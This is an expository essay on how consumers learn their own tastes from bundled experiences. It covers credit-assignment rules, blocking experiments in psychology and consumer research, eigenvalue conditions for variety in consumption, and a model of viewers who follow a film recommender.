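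The designer also has to know how large a listener's mistakes are relative to each other, which means knowing something about her true tastes that she doesn't. Della Lena and colleagues argue that a company could find this out for customers on average, by running surveys and market experiments that no individual customer could run. This works in their model because enjoyment adds up, so a crowd of customers with the same history behaves like one representative customer. But an individual may differ from the average. A listener who overvalues jazz by 0.2 but is right about folk would enjoy (2, 1) by 0.2 less than she expected, even if it fitted the average customer perfectly. To fit individuals better, a recommender would need to know both what each user enjoys and what she expects to enjoy.

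Noise can also change which mix produces zero expected surprise. Suppose the listener hears (2, 1) on a bad evening and gets 2.7 points instead of 3. The rule lowers her estimate for folk to 0.8 and leaves jazz at 1.2. The same playlist will now surprise her by +0.2 on average, and the new zero-surprise mix is one track of each. A designer who wants to avoid expected surprise would have to switch to that mix. But if he keeps playing (2, 1), her estimate for folk rises to 0.84 after the next playlist and returns toward 0.9 over time. It never reaches 1, because estimates of 0.9 and 1.2 already predict the playlist correctly. Constant repetition can therefore preserve a mistake even if no one tracks her beliefs, which is why the variety of what she consumes matters in the long run.

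The calculation also assumes that she knows her baseline, the enjoyment she would get from an evening without music. If she overestimates it by 0.1, (2, 1) will disappoint her by 0.1, while three folk tracks and one jazz track will turn out as expected. The designer therefore has to get the total number of tracks right as well as the mix. If the genres affect each other, for example because folk sounds better after jazz, he also has to know how wrong she is about that effect. Della Lena and colleagues show that a zero-surprise mix of two goods still exists in that case.

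Precise manipulation of this kind therefore looks difficult, but a service can more easily do harm by accident. If it plays folk and jazz in equal amounts, perhaps because the listener once did, it will make this listener undervalue folk even more, though it has no information about her tastes.

### Do people share out credit this way?

People's opinions might change roughly as the rule predicts, even though few people could invert a matrix in their heads. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, using cues that come before an outcome such as food or an electric shock. The cues correspond to the goods in a bundle, and the outcome to enjoyment.

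*Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes how psychologists usually test people for an effect called forward blocking. Participants first see that cue A leads to an outcome. Then they see the same outcome follow A and B together on some trials and a new pair, C and D, on others. When they judge whether B causes the outcome, they often rate it well below C or D, although all three have come before the outcome equally often. This happens because the outcome is no surprise when B appears. Participants already expect it from A, so they don't credit B.

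Forward blocking fits the rule of Della Lena and colleagues, but it also fits a much simpler one that the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972. As Gershman (2015) explains in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, a learner who follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule adds up the values of the cues present, compares the sum with what happens, and adjusts only those cues' values. She doesn't track how uncertain she is or which cues she has seen together. In the music example, a jazz track could never change her opinion of folk.

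Reversing the order of the training can distinguish between the two rules. In backward blocking, people first learn that A and B together lead to an outcome, and then see A alone lead to it. If they then rate B as a weaker predictor than before, they have revised their opinion of a cue that was absent. *Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure* describes an experiment by Chapman that found such revisions. Participants learned that the pair AB and the pair CD both led to an outcome. They then saw that A alone led to it, while C alone did not. Afterward they rated B as a weaker predictor than D, although neither had appeared in the second phase.

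In *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, Dayan and Kakade (2001) explain backward blocking with a Kalman filter, a method for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The filter's update has the same form as the rule for dividing a surprise. The learner first finds that a light and a sound together bring a reward. This tells her the sum of their values, so her uncertainties about them become negatively linked, as they did for folk and jazz. When the light alone then brings the whole reward, she concludes that the sound contributed little.

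Suppose the reward is worth 1, and the learner starts out believing that both cues are worth nothing, giving that belief the weight of one trial. After ten trials with both cues, she values each at 0.48. After ten more with the light alone, the rule gives values of 0.92 for the light and 0.08 for the sound. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, her estimate for the sound wouldn't change during the light-only trials.

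Dayan and Kakade's Kalman filter adds the assumption that the true values may drift over time, so the learner's uncertainty grows between trials and recent evidence counts for more. Without drift, the filter becomes the rule of Della Lena and colleagues. Gershman shows that the filter also reproduces the reverse of backward blocking. When experimenters train a subject on two cues together and then present one without the reward, responses to the other recover. The disappointing jazz track that improves the listener's opinion of folk follows the same pattern.

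Other experiments fit less well. The rule without drift ignores the order of experiences, since the best fit to a history is the same whichever part came first. It therefore predicts forward and backward blocking of equal strength. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* (Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) reports only backward blocking. In the online experiments, people saw pictures of everyday objects one after another and had to decide quickly whether the second was electronic. The researchers didn't tell them that the first picture predicted the second, but people responded faster to pictures that followed the usual pattern. In the forward test, the 50 participants in the analysis learned more about the supposedly blocked picture than about the comparison picture. In the backward test, seeing the other picture alone weakened what participants had learned about the blocked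 picture. Dayan and Kakade report that backward blocking is robust in people but doesn't appear in every kind of animal experiment.

Blocking can depend on what people believe about the cues. In *Backward and forward blocking in human electrodermal conditioning*, coloured cues signalled an electric shock. Participants showed both kinds of blocking if the instructions suggested that two danger signals together would bring a double shock, but neither kind if the instructions said that two signals would bring a single shock, just as one would. The equation for enjoyment similarly assumes that the enjoyment from goods consumed together adds up. A listener who thinks a playlist is as good as its best song has no reason to divide her enjoyment among the songs as the rule requires.

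Time to think may matter too. *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition* describes an experiment by Vadillo and Matute in which people judged cues under time pressure. They rated the added cue above the comparison cues, the opposite of blocking. People hurrying through a feed might similarly credit something merely because it came with something they liked, though the experiment didn't involve tastes.

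### Brands, floors and rudders

The consumer experiments closest to this question concern whitewater rafts. In *Consumer Learning and Brand Equity*, Van Osselaer and Alba (2000) tested whether learning about a brand first would stop people from learning which physical features make a product good. In their first experiment, 40 students viewed descriptions of rafts on a computer, with each raft marked as high or low quality. All the good rafts had one brand name and a tubular floor, and all the bad ones had another brand name and an I-beam floor. Half the students saw only these twelve descriptions. The others first saw four extra ones that gave the brand and quality but not the floor. In some versions, another physical feature took the place of the brand.

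All the students then judged eight new rafts, which covered every combination of the features. Van Osselaer and Alba calculated the weight each group put on the floor by taking the share of better-floored rafts that students judged to be good and subtracting the share of worse-floored rafts that they judged to be good. A weight of 1 would mean that the floor decided every judgement, and 0 that it made no difference. The four extra descriptions cut the weight on the floor from 0.60 to 0.21.

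They repeated the comparison under several conditions. In each row of the table, people in the right-hand column had learned first that the brand predicted quality, though in the first experiment some of them had instead learned this about a physical feature.

| Experiment | Feature added later | Weight without earlier learning | Weight with earlier learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40 people) | Floor | 0.60 | 0.21 |
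| 2 (111 people), judging overall quality | Rudder | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 2, judging steering | Rudder | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 2b (68 people), the same rafts in both phases | Floor | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 3 (82 people), one brand for each type of floor | Floor | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 3, two brands for each type of floor | Floor | 0.93 | 0.62 |

People gave the rudder more weight when judging steering, as common sense would suggest, but knowing the brand first still reduced that weight considerably. Doubling the number of descriptions of rafts with rudders made no clear difference. In the third experiment, two good brands shared one type of floor, so the floor was a simpler explanation of quality than the brand, but blocking still occurred.

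People can notice that a later feature goes with quality and still not use it in their judgements. In a further experiment with 52 people, van Osselaer and Alba asked how often good and bad rafts had each type of rudder. Among those who made their quality judgements first, 19 judged by brand alone, and 15 of these could recall at least roughly that good rafts tended to have one type of rudder.

Experiment 2b tested whether people re-examine old evidence. At the end, van Osselaer and Alba told one group that the rafts in the first set of descriptions were exactly the same as those in the second. This meant that every good raft had always had the better floor, so neither set could show whether the brand or the floor explained a raft's quality. Anyone who re-examined all the evidence should have stopped favoring the brand as the explanation, but the group still favored it. Van Osselaer and Alba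 conclude that people did "very little retrospective processing".

This result counts against the idea that learners store and reconsider every experience. It doesn't rule out the updating rule, which needs only the current estimates and W, and can process experiences one at a time, in order. Under that rule, a learner who had recorded the first rafts as having no known floor would also have shown blocking, and there would have been nothing left to correct when the late announcement came.

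The fourth experiment, which split 51 people into two groups, is harder to reconcile with the rule. One group first saw rafts whose brand and fabric both predicted quality. In the second phase, the fabric disappeared, and brand and floor both predicted quality. Under the rule, a learner who began equally unsure about all three features would give about two thirds of the credit to the brand, which predicted quality in both phases, and one third to the floor. This group did the reverse on average, with a weight of 0.25 on the brand and 0.58 on the floor. The other group, for whom the fabric had predicted nothing, showed the usual blocking, with 0.59 on the brand and 0.35 on the floor. The rule can produce the first group's preference for the floor if people start out much more willing to credit a physical feature than a name. If the initial variance were four times as large for the physical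 features as for the brand, the rule would give the brand a third of the credit and the floor two thirds. The groups in the earlier experiments who met brand and floor at the same time do seem to have favoured the floor. But a rule that needs a different starting point for each experiment is hard to test, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain the result in the same way.

None of the raft experiments trained people on two features together and then on one alone, so they don't directly test whether people revise their opinion of something absent. The computer also supplied the quality labels, so people didn't have to work out how much of their enjoyment came from each part of an experience. Enjoyment is vaguer than a label and changes from day to day.

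### If listeners use the simpler rule

The evidence supports the claim that people learn from surprises and let the parts of a bundle compete for credit. It is less reliable for the claim that they also revise their opinions of things they haven't just experienced. That is a reason to check what would happen if the listener with estimates of 0.9 and 1.2 followed the Rescorla–Wagner rule, adjusting her estimate for each genre on a playlist in proportion to how much of it she heard.

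She would still learn nothing from the playlist (2, 1), because she would still get the 3 points she expected. Repeating (1, 1) would still take her estimates to 0.85 and 1.15. But hearing the jazz track alone would now correct only her estimate for jazz and leave folk at 0.9. She would lose the benefit of revising her estimate for an absent good, while both kinds of harm would remain.

The simpler rule would also make mixed playlists more likely to mislead her, because a surprise would always move her estimates of every genre on the playlist in the same direction. If she overvalues one genre and undervalues the other, any surprise must make one of the mistakes worse. Suppose a playlist of three folk tracks and one jazz track gives her 4 points when she expects 3.9. Given her history, the full rule would raise her estimate of folk and lower her estimate of jazz, correcting both. The simpler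 rule would raise both estimates, so she would overvalue jazz even more.

Judging a folk track by itself improves her estimate of folk under either rule, even if she hears it in a playlist she likes. The raft experiments give weak evidence that asking people about one part at a time might help. When van Osselaer and Alba asked about the rudder before the quality judgements, 12 of 25 people judged by brand alone, compared with 19 of 26 when they asked afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, and recalling a rudder is easier than separating one song's effect from the mood of an evening.

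## How varied consumption must be for mistakes to fade

Judging one folk track by itself makes a listener's opinion of folk a little more accurate. Whether all her mistakes fade over the years depends on how varied her listening is. Della Lena and colleagues work out how much variety she needs if she follows the full updating rule, and the answer depends on the co-occurrence matrix, Z.

### Information in each direction

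The listener from the earlier example enjoys folk and jazz equally, at 1 point a track, but believes folk is worth 0.9 and jazz 1.2. She has heard one track of each alone and one playlist with both. All three experiences help her judge the genres' combined value, but only the single tracks help her judge the difference between their values.

The information she has gathered can be measured in any direction, meaning a list of weights, one for each genre, whose squares add up to 1. The weights 1/√2 and 1/√2 (about 0.71 each) correspond to the sum of the two values, and 1/√2 and −1/√2 correspond to the difference. Each experience's contribution is found by multiplying the number of tracks of each genre by that genre's weight, adding the results and squaring the total. Her information in that direction is the sum of these contributions over her history. For the sum of the two values, the two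 single tracks contribute 0.5 each and the playlist contributes 2, for a total of 3. For the difference, the single tracks again contribute 0.5 each but the playlist contributes nothing, for a total of 1.

Of all directions, the first has the most information and the second has the least. The two directions are the eigenvectors of Z, and the amounts of information, 3 and 1, are its eigenvalues, usually written λ. With n goods there are n of each. The variance of her estimate along an eigenvector is σ²/λ, so it is σ²/3 for the sum and σ² for the difference. Adding these gives her total expected squared error, 4σ²/3, which is also σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of W. She knows least about the difference, which is what she needs to know to choose between a folk track and a jazz track.

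In the first part of Proposition 4, Della Lena and colleagues state that her estimates approach her true preferences if and only if the smallest eigenvalue of Z grows without limit. The total error is the sum of σ²/λ over the eigenvalues λ of Z, so it can't approach zero if even one term stops shrinking.

The simplest way this can happen is that a service stops offering her a good, as when folk music drops out of her feed.

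Two goods can also appear only together. In the film data that Della Lena and colleagues use, Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint of the *Harry Potter* series appear in exactly the same films. These films give no information about the difference between the two actors, so Z has no inverse and the updating rule can't assign them separate values. The consumer in the model then treats the pair as a single good. A film with only one of them would be enough for the consumer to start telling them apart.

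Finally, a person can consume everything regularly but always in the same pattern. If the listener hears the playlist with one track of each genre every day for a year, the largest eigenvalue rises from 3 to 733 but the smallest stays at 1, so she ends the year as unsure as before about which genre she prefers.

### Which bundles teach the most

To compare bundles, Della Lena and colleagues scale them all to the same length, so that the squares of the amounts add up to 1. One whole track has this length, and so does a playlist with 0.71 of a track of each genre.

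After t bundles of unit length, the total expected squared error for n goods is at least σ²n²/t (Proposition 4, second part). Each bundle adds 1 to the sum of Z's eigenvalues, so that sum is t. The error is σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues' reciprocals, which is smallest when all n eigenvalues equal t/n. Trying each good alone, equally often, achieves this minimum. If amounts can't be negative, this is the only way to achieve it, because any bundle with two or more goods makes an off-diagonal entry of Z positive, and no later bundle can reduce that entry.

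Proposition 5 concerns the next bundle for someone who already has a history. It identifies the most and least informative choices from Z alone, so a service can use it without knowing what she likes or what she believes she likes. A popularity-biased bundle follows the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the strongest pattern of joint consumption in her history. A correlation-breaking bundle follows the one with the smallest eigenvalue. Each raises its own eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so it reduces the total error by

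σ²/λ − σ²/(λ + 1)

For this listener, the popularity-biased bundle is 0.71 of a track of each genre, and it reduces the error by σ²/3 − σ²/4 = σ²/12. A single track of either genre reduces it by σ²/3. The correlation-breaking bundle is 0.71 of a folk track and minus 0.71 of a jazz track. It reduces the error by σ² − σ²/2 = σ²/2, but a music service can't offer a negative amount of a track.

Della Lena and colleagues also express the result through the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which measures how uneven the consumer's knowledge is. If the ratio starts at 3, one popularity-biased bundle raises it to 4, while one correlation-breaking bundle lowers it to 1.5.

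The best choice for a single step is not always the best one to repeat. The table shows where the listener would be after ten more bundles of unit length.

| Next ten bundles | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Total expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1 | 3 | 1.333σ² |
| The same popularity-biased bundle | 1 | 13 | 1.077σ² |
| The same correlation-breaking bundle | 3 | 11 | 0.424σ² |
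| Single tracks, alternating genres | 6 | 8 | 0.292σ² |
| A new correlation-breaking bundle each time | 7 | 7 | 0.286σ² |

The popularity-biased bundle remains the least informative choice no matter how often she hears it. The correlation-breaking bundle soon fills the gap it was chosen to fill, so the service has to recalculate it each time. Alternating single tracks works almost as well and requires no calculation.

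Della Lena and colleagues also simulate this listener's estimates without noise. If she hears only the popularity-biased bundle, they settle at 0.85 and 1.15, as they did when she kept hearing one track of each genre. If she hears only the correlation-breaking bundle, both approach 1.05. She overvalues both genres slightly but knows that she likes them equally. Both estimates go to 1 only when she hears the alternating single tracks.

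### An exercise with film stars

The film data show what these bundles look like with many goods. Of the more than 140,000 films in the IMDb database, 986 had usable box-office figures. Della Lena and colleagues kept the actors who appeared in at least six of those films, then removed two whose films exactly matched another actor's. That left the 121 actors and 680 films, released between 1964 and 2020. The data list at most four actors per film and give earnings in 2022 dollars.

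In the popularity-biased bundle, Eddie Murphy has the largest weight, at 0.77, followed by Cameron Diaz at 0.36 and Mike Myers at 0.30. All three are lead voices in the *Shrek* films, so another *Shrek* film would be close to the least informative film a studio could release. The correlation-breaking bundle is almost entirely William Shatner, at 0.70, and Leonard Nimoy, at −0.68. The two nearly always appear together, in *Star Trek*, so the audience would learn most from a film with only one of them.

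In principle, 121 well-chosen films would give the audience enough variety to value each actor separately. With the films taken in order of release, the audience didn't have that variety until film 554, *Puss in Boots* in 2011, when the smallest eigenvalue first rose above zero. It took this long partly because many of the actors entered the data late.

The final baseline for a film is $279 million. Julie Andrews adds $260 million, Harrison Ford $181 million and Daniel Radcliffe $70 million, though Radcliffe's figure belongs to him and Grint jointly. The equation also has no term for a film's franchise or budget, so an actor who appears mainly in a successful series gets credit for the series.

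Della Lena and colleagues say the exercise illustrates the mechanism and isn't evidence for the model. The data couldn't provide that evidence, because people buy a ticket before they see the film, so earnings partly measure what they expected. Nobody recorded what any viewer thought of an actor before or after seeing the film.

### Popular with whom?

Della Lena and colleagues give Netflix's "Top 10" lists, YouTube's "Trending" page and Amazon's "Best Sellers" as examples of popularity-biased exposure. But these lists reflect what everyone else has consumed, while Z records one person's consumption. The two match if all users share the same history, which Della Lena and colleagues assume when they treat a crowd as one representative consumer.

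Popularity in the model's sense can differ a great deal from popularity with the public when a listener has unusual habits. Suppose she has heard twenty folk tracks and one chart hit, each on its own. Another folk track would reduce her total expected squared error by σ²/20 − σ²/21, or σ²/420. A second chart hit would reduce it by σ²/2, which is 210 times as much. For her, a song from the public chart is close to a correlation-breaking recommendation. A personalised feed that kept playing her obscure folk would be popularity-biased in the model's sense, even if hardly anyone else had heard of the musicians.

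A researcher would therefore need individual users' histories to find out whether a recommender slows learning. A researcher who looked only at how often it recommends bestsellers could reach the wrong conclusion about the users whose tastes are furthest from the average.

### Whole tracks and negative tracks

The claim that people learn their tastes fastest from single goods depends on giving every bundle the same vector length. Under that assumption, an even mix of two genres contains only 0.71 of a track of each. A real playlist contains whole tracks, so the assumption makes mixed playlists look less useful for learning than they are.

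Suppose a listener with no history wants to learn about folk, jazz and blues from three experiences. If she hears one track of each alone, the variance of each estimate is σ². She could instead hear three pairs: folk with jazz, folk with blues, and jazz with blues. To estimate folk, she adds her enjoyment of the two pairs that contain it, subtracts her enjoyment of the third, and halves the result. The jazz and blues cancel out, leaving three noise terms, each halved, so the variance is 3σ²/4. The same goes for the other two genres, so the pairs give her better estimates than the single tracks.

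Statisticians know this effect from the problem of weighing several light objects on an imprecise balance. The University of Toronto's *An elegant design due to Hotelling* (2006) describes a solution for eight objects and eight weighings on a two-pan balance. Every weighing uses all eight objects, arranged differently between the pans. This reduces the variance of each estimated weight to σ²/8, compared with σ² if each object is weighed once alone.

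The gain depends on the balance being as precise with a heavy load as with a light one, and people's enjoyment may not work like that. If every track adds its own independent noise, a pair has a variance of 2σ², and the three pairs give a variance of 1.5σ² for each genre, which is higher than the σ² from one single track per genre. Pairs give better estimates only if a pair's variance is less than 4/3 of a single track's. They also take twice as long to hear, and in the same time she could hear six single tracks, two of each genre, which would reduce the variance to 0.5σ². Pairs therefore suit a service that can ask for only a few ratings, while single tracks suit one whose users have little time. The calculation also assumes that she can subtract one experience from another as the updating rule requires, which the raft experiments give some reason to doubt.

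Even with whole tracks, the popularity-biased bundle reduces error less than a single track does. For the listener who has already heard folk and jazz alone and together, a playlist with a whole track of each would reduce the total error by about 0.13σ², compared with 0.33σ² for a single track. Even if she repeated the playlist forever, it could remove only the σ²/3 that comes from her uncertainty about the sum, which is the same amount that one single track removes.

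A more basic problem is that the correlation-breaking bundle calls for negative amounts of some films, but people can't watch less than none of a film. In the weighing problem, an object in the opposite pan counts as a negative amount, but a recommender is more like a spring balance, which can only add weights together. Jacroux and Notz (1983), in *On the Optimality of Spring Balance Weighing Designs*, derive the best designs under that restriction.

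With two genres and no negative amounts, the service's best option is a single track, which achieves two thirds of the ideal reduction. With more goods, a mixture can do better. The consumer with the chain of four goods, for example, has tried each good alone and each with the next. Her correlation-breaking bundle contains all four goods in amounts of equal size, but the amounts of goods 1 and 3 are negative. The table compares this bundle with ones a service could offer, all of unit length.

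| Next bundle | Reduction in total expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Popularity-biased (mostly goods 2 and 3) | 0.04σ² |
| Good 2 or good 3 alone | 0.22σ² |
| Goods 1 and 4 together | 0.22σ² |
| Good 1 or good 4 alone | 0.28σ² |
| Goods 2 and 4 together | 0.34σ² |
| Correlation-breaking (not possible with films or songs) | 0.50σ² |

Della Lena and colleagues suggest that a platform could approximate the ideal by favouring goods with few connections in the user's history. Here those are goods 1 and 4, and each is the best choice by itself. But offering them together is worse than offering either alone. Goods 2 and 4 make a better pair because the user has tried both with good 3. If she has given good 3 too much credit, she has probably given both of them too little, so their errors add up to a larger surprise. A service recommending two goods together should therefore look for a pair that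 the user has tried with the same third good but never with each other.

### When the recommender reacts to her

So far, the variety of her listening hasn't depended on her reactions to it. But a recommender chooses the next item partly based on her reaction to the last, and so does a listener who chooses for herself. Chance then affects both her estimates and what she hears next. Bandit algorithms, like many recommenders, choose repeatedly among options and learn from the results. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) notes that standard estimates from data collected this way are in general biased and may never reach the truth.

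Engineers met this problem when they built controllers that learn about a machine while running it. According to Hu and Ljung's *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, it was generally believed in the 1970s that estimates would converge if the smallest eigenvalue kept growing. Anderson and Taylor (1979) proved convergence when the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, also stays bounded. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, then found a much weaker requirement, which is that the smallest eigenvalue grows faster than the logarithm of the largest.

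The extra requirement matters, for example, when a service hides a listener's mistakes from her. Suppose the service knows her errors and, after every playlist, chooses a next mix that won't surprise her on average. Noise shifts her estimates slightly each time, so the mix keeps changing slightly too. If the noise is small enough for her two errors to keep their opposite signs, these changes make the smallest eigenvalue grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of playlists. Her expected errors never change, because no playlist moves her estimates in either direction on average, even though the first part of Proposition 4 implies that her mistakes should fade. Della Lena and colleagues say such playlists fail because they lack variety. With noise, the variety keeps growing, but too slowly to meet Lai and Wei's condition.

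The condition is not hard to meet. If a service devotes one playlist in fifty to a single track from a randomly chosen genre, the smallest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of playlists, which is much faster than logarithmically. The condition is unnecessary for goods that are only tried by themselves. The consumer's estimate for such a good is the average of its trials, and it approaches the true value as long as the trials never stop, no matter who decides when they happen.

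Mistakes can still fade when the condition fails. *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning* (Christopeit and Massmann, 2013) gives an example from economics in which people's forecasts affect the outcomes they later learn from. In this example, the smallest eigenvalue grows only as fast as the logarithm of the largest, but the estimates still converge.

Even if her estimates eventually become right, they may be less certain than W implies. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) explains that when an algorithm chooses the data, a reliable margin of error may have to be wider than the usual one by a factor that grows with the number of goods and, slowly, with the number of experiences. The usual margin remains valid if the algorithm is "stable". For a simple choice among options, this means roughly that chance has little effect on how often each option comes up in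 the long run. The hot stove effect clearly violates this condition, since a listener might hear a band twice or two hundred times depending on whether it happened to play badly the first time she heard it.

### What single tracks cannot teach

Single tracks come out well in most of these comparisons, but they have two weaknesses.

The first concerns her baseline. Suppose she thinks an evening without music is worth 0.3 points less than it really is. She will credit the music with 0.3 points she would have had anyway. If she hears one track an evening, she will overvalue both folk and jazz by 0.3, and no amount of listening will correct this. Proposition 4 no longer holds, because the smallest eigenvalue can grow forever while the error stays.

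An equal error for both genres doesn't affect which one she prefers, though it might lead her to play music when she would rather have silence. Her ranking becomes less accurate if the genres come in different amounts. If she always hears jazz one track at a time and folk five tracks at a time, she overvalues each jazz track by 0.3 points, but each folk track by only 0.06 because the same error is spread over five tracks. She then prefers jazz, although she enjoys both genres equally.

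She can't learn the baseline along with everything else if she hears exactly one track every evening. If the baseline were 1 point higher and each genre were worth 1 point less, every evening's total would be unchanged. She needs some evenings without music, or some with more tracks than others. A feed that never stops makes this harder, because she rarely goes without music.

The second weakness is that she can't learn from single tracks how goods affect each other. In the extension that allows for these effects, she must also learn how much having two goods together adds to or takes away from her enjoyment of them. Della Lena and colleagues point out that she then has to try the goods both alone and in pairs. With twenty genres, there are 190 pairs to try.

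If the listener with three experiences allows for these effects, she has three things to estimate: folk, jazz and the effect of combining them. The variance of her estimate for each genre rises from 2σ²/3 to σ², and the variance for the combination effect is 3σ². After a disappointing jazz track, she concludes that jazz is worse than she thought and that the two genres go together better, but she no longer raises her opinion of folk. So whether she revises her opinion of music she didn't hear depends partly on whether she believes that her enjoyment of a combination is the sum of her enjoyment of its parts.

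Della Lena and colleagues try this with the film data too, using 14 actors who appeared often enough both before and after film 554. They form 12 pairs across 17 films. The estimate for Leonardo DiCaprio alone is positive, but the estimates for his pairings with Cate Blanchett and with Mark Wahlberg are negative. With so few films, one hit or flop can decide the estimate for a pair. An individual viewer would have even less data, so she would probably have to rely on a recommender with data on many other people who had tried the same combinations.

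## Film viewers who always follow the recommender

A recommender with data on many other people can find a viewer better films than she would find herself, but she may learn less about her own tastes by following it. Rafieian and Zuo study this trade-off in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning* by comparing a viewer who chooses every film herself with one who always watches what the recommender suggests. The recommender in their model is designed only for the viewer's enjoyment, so if following it slows her learning, the cause is the accuracy of the recommendations and not a conflict of interest.

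### Features she can't see in advance

Rafieian and Zuo treat each film as a bundle of features. Search features, such as genre and running time, are visible before she watches. She discovers experience features, such as a surprise ending, only by watching. With the two kinds separated, the equation for her enjoyment becomes

u = xₛ·βₛ + xₑ·βₑ + ε

where xₛ lists the film's search features and xₑ its experience features. After each film she revises her estimates by the same rule for dividing a surprise as in the model of Della Lena and colleagues, but she starts with an opinion about every feature.

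Suppose two comedies have the same search features, but their experience features would add 1 point to her enjoyment of the first and subtract 1 point from her enjoyment of the second. She can only guess which she would enjoy more. Half the time she picks the worse film and loses 2 points, so she loses 1 point per choice on average. Knowing her own tastes better would not help, because she lacks information about the films.

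### Choosing alone by Thompson sampling

The viewer who chooses for herself also has to decide when to explore. Rafieian and Zuo assume that she uses Thompson sampling, which *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes as widely used for such decisions. Before each film, she draws one possible set of tastes at random from her beliefs, with more likely sets drawn more often. She picks the film that would be best if those were her tastes, judging by search features alone. Then she watches it, updates her beliefs and draws again.

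Suppose the listener who rates jazz at 5 and folk at 4 is uncertain about both ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for jazz and 2 points for folk. Her random draw will put folk ahead about 31% of the time, so she will play folk on about three evenings in ten. If she were as sure about folk as about jazz, she would play it only 8% of the time. In general, her chance of picking an option equals the probability she gives it of being the best.

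This makes the self-chooser a better learner than the listener who settled on jazz and never went back to folk. Rafieian and Zuo chose Thompson sampling because it is simple enough for a person to use, whereas the ideal plan for a long series of choices is too complex to work out.

### How the system learns from other people

Rafieian and Zuo assume that people's tastes are similar enough for a few underlying factors to account for them. In technical terms, they assume that the table of every viewer's expected enjoyment of every film has low rank, so it can be reproduced from r numbers for each viewer and r for each film, where r is small.

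Suppose r is 2. As in the standard approach, the system predicts a viewer's enjoyment from a film's scores on the two factors and her weights for them. It already has the scores from the ratings of other people who watched the film, so the scores reflect its experience features too. The system only has to learn a new viewer's two weights, and without noise two suitable films would be enough. A viewer with separate weights for 50 features would need at least 50 films to learn them all, but she may know more about herself at the start.

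The system also uses Thompson sampling. It draws possible values for her r weights and recommends the film that would be best for her if those values were right.

### How the losses grow

Regret is the enjoyment a person loses by not choosing the best available item. Rafieian and Zuo add it up over T films. Let g be the average gap between the best film for the viewer and the best one she could identify from search features if she knew her tastes exactly. For the self-chooser, they derive

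gT ≤ regret ≤ gT + √(2(σ² + σₑ²)sHT)

Here s is the number of search features, σ² is the variance of the noise, and σₑ² is the variance that experience features add to her enjoyment. H, the entropy of her beliefs about which film is best, measures her uncertainty. It is zero if she is sure, and ln K if she thinks K films are equally likely to be the best.

The term gT is her loss from features she can't see, and it grows in proportion to the number of films she watches. The square-root term is an upper limit on what she loses while learning her tastes, and it is zero if she already knows them.

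The gap g is larger when experience features matter more and when the catalogue is longer. A longer catalogue is more likely to include a film she would love for reasons she can't see before watching it. Suppose search and experience features have independent, normally distributed effects on enjoyment, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Then g is about 0.39 points with 20 films and about 0.75 with 3,706.

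For the follower, the bound is

regret ≤ √(2σ²rH′T)

where H′ is the system's initial uncertainty about which film is best for her. There is no gT term, because the system's scores for each film include its experience features. If both viewers watch four times as many films, the self-chooser's unavoidable loss quadruples, while the follower's bound only doubles. The follower's average loss per film therefore approaches zero, but the self-chooser's never falls below g.

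The square root comes from an argument by Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. Let ℓₜ be the expected loss on film t, and Iₜ the information that the viewer's reaction gives the system about which film is best. The ratio ℓₜ²/Iₜ is roughly the price the system pays for each bit of information, as *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) puts it. Rafieian and Zuo derive a limit of 2σ²r for this ratio, so a large expected loss has to bring a lot of information. But the system can't gain more than H′ in total, because that is all it lacked at the start. Therefore

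(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T)² ≤ T(ℓ₁² + … + ℓ_T²) ≤ 2σ²rH′T

and taking the square root gives the bound.

The constant in this bound is too small. If σ were zero, the formula would give a regret of zero, yet a system that knew nothing about a viewer would still recommend some poor films at first. The argument works if we replace σ² with σ² + v, where v is the largest variance in the system's initial predictions of her enjoyment. The bound still grows with the square root of T, so the comparison between the two viewers still holds, but the follower may need to watch more films before a benefit is certain.

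Rafieian and Zuo illustrate their result with σ = 0.5 and r = 40, values based on earlier work on film recommendations. Their formula guarantees that the follower is ahead after about 300 films, given 3,706 films, the gap of 0.75 from the example, and a system that starts with no information. With the corrected constant and v = 0.5, the figure is about 900. Both figures are worst cases, and a real follower could be ahead much sooner.

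Rafieian and Zuo conclude that depending on a recommender can be rational even for someone who knows her own tastes and can search for films without effort. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption about the memory of a viewer who chooses for herself. In their theory, the catalogue never changes and she can rewatch films, but she always judges a film by its search features, even if she has already seen it. If she could use her memory to return to films she had loved, her loss per film might also approach zero. The assumption fits viewers of a service that keeps adding new films better than it fits listeners who replay their favourite albums.

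The follower's bound also requires the r factors to cover everything she enjoys. If they leave something out, she too has a gap that never closes. The system must also know how much she enjoyed each film. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) analyses a recommender that learns only from whether users follow or reject its suggestions. As the suggestions improve, users rarely reject them, so the system stops learning while its advice is still flawed, and total regret grows almost in proportion to time.

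### Replaying a million ratings

To measure these effects in practice, Rafieian and Zuo used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. They selected 400 users who had each rated more than 420 films and treated each rating as a measure of how much the user enjoyed the film. They described every film by 51 features, namely its average rating and the 50 most common tags, such as "good soundtrack".

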